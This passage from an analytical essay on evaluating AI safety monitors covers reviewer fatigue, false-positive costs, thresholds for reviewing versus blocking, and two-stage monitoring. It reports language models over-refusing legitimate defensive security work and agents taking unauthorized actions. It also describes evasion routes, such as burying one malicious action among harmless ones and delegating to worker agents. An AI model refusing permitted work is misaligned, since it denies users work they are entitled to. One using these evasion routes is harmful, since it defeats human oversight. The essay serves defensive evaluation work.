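Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reason to doubt that assumption. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the company's reviewers caught only 13.6% of the harmful runs they examined, the cost of finding one would rise from $420 to about $3,100.

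Trained reviewers would probably do better than testers who were trying to finish a coding task in an unfamiliar project. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through them fastest, so fatigue may not explain the decline. Anthropic published the study to support its automatic alternative to these requests.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used hospital records to study 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting any reminder. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders for the same patient rose, but not as clinicians saw more patients. Clinicians did not become less responsive to new reminders over time. The study was observational, but it suggests that a company should combine repeated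 flags from the same nightly job before sending them to a reviewer.

Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the guard sent only 64% of actions. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. In the simulation, this attack succeeded 40% of the time when the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never when it sent 26%.

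People also turn monitors off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests bypassed. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts, and in some cases staff disabled alarms. If a quarter of runs bypassed the whole-plan reviewer, and harm was as common in those runs as in the rest, the reviewer's recall across all runs would fall from 90% to 67.5%.

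Other users switch to a different model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's investigation of a break-in by an autonomous AI system. The company first tried commercial models, but their guardrails blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it analysed more than 17,000 recorded events on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was more critical in an interview with Fortune (2026), saying defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack.

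False positives can heavily affect defensive security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to language models while defending computer systems in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but the rate varied widely by task.

| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
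| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Telling the models that the work was authorized did not reduce refusals. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement, and 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues rewrote the same requests without it. The models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. The Hugging Face incident suggests that the problem persists.

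C in the formula therefore has to include the user's loss when benign work is blocked, as well as the reviewer's time. Otherwise, a provider that doesn't bear that loss will set the threshold too low.

### Review and blocking need different thresholds

Wrongly blocking an audit costs more than reviewing it, so blocking requires stronger evidence. Suppose that stopping a leak averts a loss of 10,000 dollars, wrongly blocking an audit costs 1,000 dollars and a review costs 20. These values are invented. If reviewers never make mistakes and decide before the email goes out, the average cost of each response is

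- 10,000p for allowing the run
- 20 for reviewing it
- 1,000(1 − p) for blocking it without review.

Review is cheaper than allowing the run when p is above 0.2%, and blocking is cheaper than review only when p is above 98%. If the company had no reviewers, blocking would be cheaper than allowing the run when p is above 1,000 / 11,000, or about 9%. At 4.8% precision, the company should therefore review the average flagged run rather than block it automatically. Blocking all 1,880 flagged runs would prevent 900,000 dollars in losses from leaks but cost 1.79 million dollars in lost work. Reviewing them would cost 37,600 dollars.

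Reviewers' mistakes narrow the range of harm probabilities in which review is the best choice. De Rooij and colleagues derive such a range for medical tests of known accuracy. For a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly blocks 5% of benign ones, the same reasoning gives a range of about 0.8% to 48%.

Blocking is not always the safe response to uncertainty either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a gate without exceptions can become unsafe when the delay would do more harm than the gate prevents. This can happen when an agent is trying to shut out an intruder.

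A company can choose among several responses according to the probability of harm and the facts that are missing.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Log the run | Very little | Weak evidence that may matter when combined with later runs |
| Ask the user | A short interruption | A missing fact that an honest user can supply |
| Hold for review | Reviewer time and some delay | Serious but uncertain harm |
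| Block | The lost work | Near-certain harm, or irreversible harm with no time for review |

In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) derived thresholds for a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask a question or refuse. Derner assigned a cost of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear one and 1 to asking an unnecessary question. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should ask once the probability that the instruction is unsafe reaches about 5%, and refuse above 60%. Derner presents the costs as preferences, not estimates, so a different operator could reasonably choose other thresholds.

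These rules need probabilities, and a suspicion score of 9 out of 10 does not mean a 90% chance of harm. Asking a model the same question ten times and counting its answers as votes may not help, because the answers are often unanimous. With probability estimates based only on such votes, two of the six model configurations Derner tested never carried out a clear instruction. A company can check its scores by measuring what share of runs with each score are harmful, after adjusting for the base rate it expects.

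Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another way to make false alarms less disruptive. When the monitor blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls a person. A false positive therefore often leads to only one retry. The limit also matters for security because every retry gives a harmful plan another chance to get through.

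### Two-stage monitoring

The same Anthropic monitor has two stages. A fast filter checks each action, and a slower model reasons only about those the filter flags. Anthropic measured the two stages together on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

| | Benign actions blocked | Unauthorized actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
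| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

A flag from the filter alone multiplies the odds of harm by about 11, while a flag from both stages multiplies them by about 208. If 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, adding the second stage would raise precision from 0.11% to 2.0%. But the two-stage monitor misses more than twice as many unauthorized actions as the filter alone. Its 17% miss rate is based on only 52 unauthorized actions, so the two-sided 95% interval is about 8 to 30%.

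An evaluator who tests two monitors separately can multiply their false-positive rates to get the rate at which both wrongly flag the same audit only if their errors are independent. If each wrongly flags 8% of audits, the product is 0.64%. But if both misread the same permissions, they flag the same audits and the combined rate stays at 8%. The correct calculation multiplies one monitor's false-positive rate by the share of its false flags that the other repeats.

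In the earlier example, a second check that cleared 19 of every 20 false flags raised the company's precision from 4.8% to about 50%. That gain would shrink if the second check misread the same permissions as the first. If it repeated half of the 800 errors on hard cases but still cleared 19 of every 20 on ordinary runs, about 450 false flags would remain and precision would be only 17%. Anthropic's two stages read the same input and nearly identical instructions, so their errors probably overlap. Anthropic measured the 0.4% rate on the complete system, so that rate already reflects any overlap.

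The first stage also limits recall. If the company placed the whole-plan reviewer behind the single-message filter, which catches 5% of composed harm, the combination could catch at most 5%. Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor avoids this limit because suspicion accumulated across conversations can also trigger its second stage. About 99% of traffic still goes through with negligible extra delay. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends saving agent judges for cases where no single record contains the evidence, such as permitted actions that together bypass a control.

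When a coordinator agent delegates a task to a worker agent, the worker receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so a monitor that reads only the worker's session may treat an unauthorized task as authorized. Anthropic therefore checks each task when it is delegated and again when the results return. The monitor can block the delegation, but on return it only adds a warning.

### Setting the threshold on separate data

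A threshold chosen on the test cases will usually perform better on those cases than on new ones. Anthropic tuned its fast filter on the same set of unauthorized actions that it used to measure misses, so the reported 6.6% miss rate is probably too low.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later ran a better test of the same product by showing Anthropic some of its successful attacks and keeping others hidden. On the hidden set, the revised monitor caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Anthropic does not report whether the revision increased false positives. A test of this kind should also hold back benign controls to measure that.

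Derner calibrated the robot's probability estimates on household instructions, then kept them fixed and derived the thresholds from the assigned penalties. The system had a significantly lower average penalty than the alternatives in all 18 household comparisons but in only 9 of 18 comparisons in unfamiliar settings, and it was never significantly worse. A company should therefore expect a monitor calibrated on one kind of work to perform somewhat worse on another.

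The evaluator should divide the scenarios into separate groups for building the monitor, setting the threshold and final testing, with each matched pair kept in the same group. The threshold-setting group also needs background traffic, weighted to match the expected base rate, because a threshold that minimizes the loss from errors on a balanced set will flag too much when harm is rare. The evaluator then fixes the threshold, the loss assumed for each type of error and the rule for disputed labels before running the final test. If the team changes the threshold after seeing the results, it needs new test cases.

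### A reporting form

The form below covers the whole-plan reviewer. All its values are invented or follow from invented values, and the ranges are two-sided 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | A joined customer record may leave the company only if the recipient's permission is current |
| Unit | One team run, from the request to the final email |
| Response to a flag | Hold the email for human review |
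| Construction of controls | Change one register entry in each harmful case, with a different scenario for every pair |
| Pairs removed | 15 of 115: 10 because agents never finished the control, 5 because labellers disagreed |
| Flags on disputed controls | 3 of 5 |
| Threshold | Set on 60 other pairs and 2,000 background runs, then fixed |
| Recall | 90 of 100 (82% to 95%) |
| FPR on matched controls | 8 of 100 (3.5% to 15%) |
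| FPR on ordinary background traffic | 3 of 3,000 (0.02% to 0.29%) |
| Pair score, counting a held run as blocked | 84 of 100 (75% to 91%) |
| Controls completed | 100 of 100 without the monitor, 92 of 100 with it |
| Over-flagging by type of work | Financial audits 1 of 50, claims audits 2 of 30, security audits 5 of 20 |
| Precision, if 1% of benign runs are hard cases | 84% at a base rate of 1 in 100, 33% at 1 in 1,000, 4.8% at 1 in 10,000, 0.5% at 1 in 100,000 |
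| Review work at 1 in 10,000 | 1,880 flags per million runs, about 21 for each harmful run found |

Security audits account for five of the eight false flags but only a fifth of the controls. Their 25% false-positive rate is very uncertain because it comes from just 20 controls, but it is a good reason to test more security audits before deployment.

A recall figure is hard to trust without a false-positive rate, because a monitor can reach high recall by blocking indiscriminately. In the study with paid testers, Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the same test. The monitor probably didn't reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately, since its false-positive rate on real tool calls was 0.4%, though that rate is for an earlier version.

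Readers can learn little from precision without the base rate, or from a false-positive rate without its unit and the source of the benign cases. For example, false positives at a rate of 0.4% per action would interrupt about a third of 100-action sessions if errors were independent.

If a report omits how the evaluator chose the threshold, or how many controls dropped out and why, its figures may come from the easiest cases and the threshold that most favours the monitor. Omitting the confidence interval is less serious if the report gives the counts and the number of independent scenarios, because readers can then calculate it themselves.
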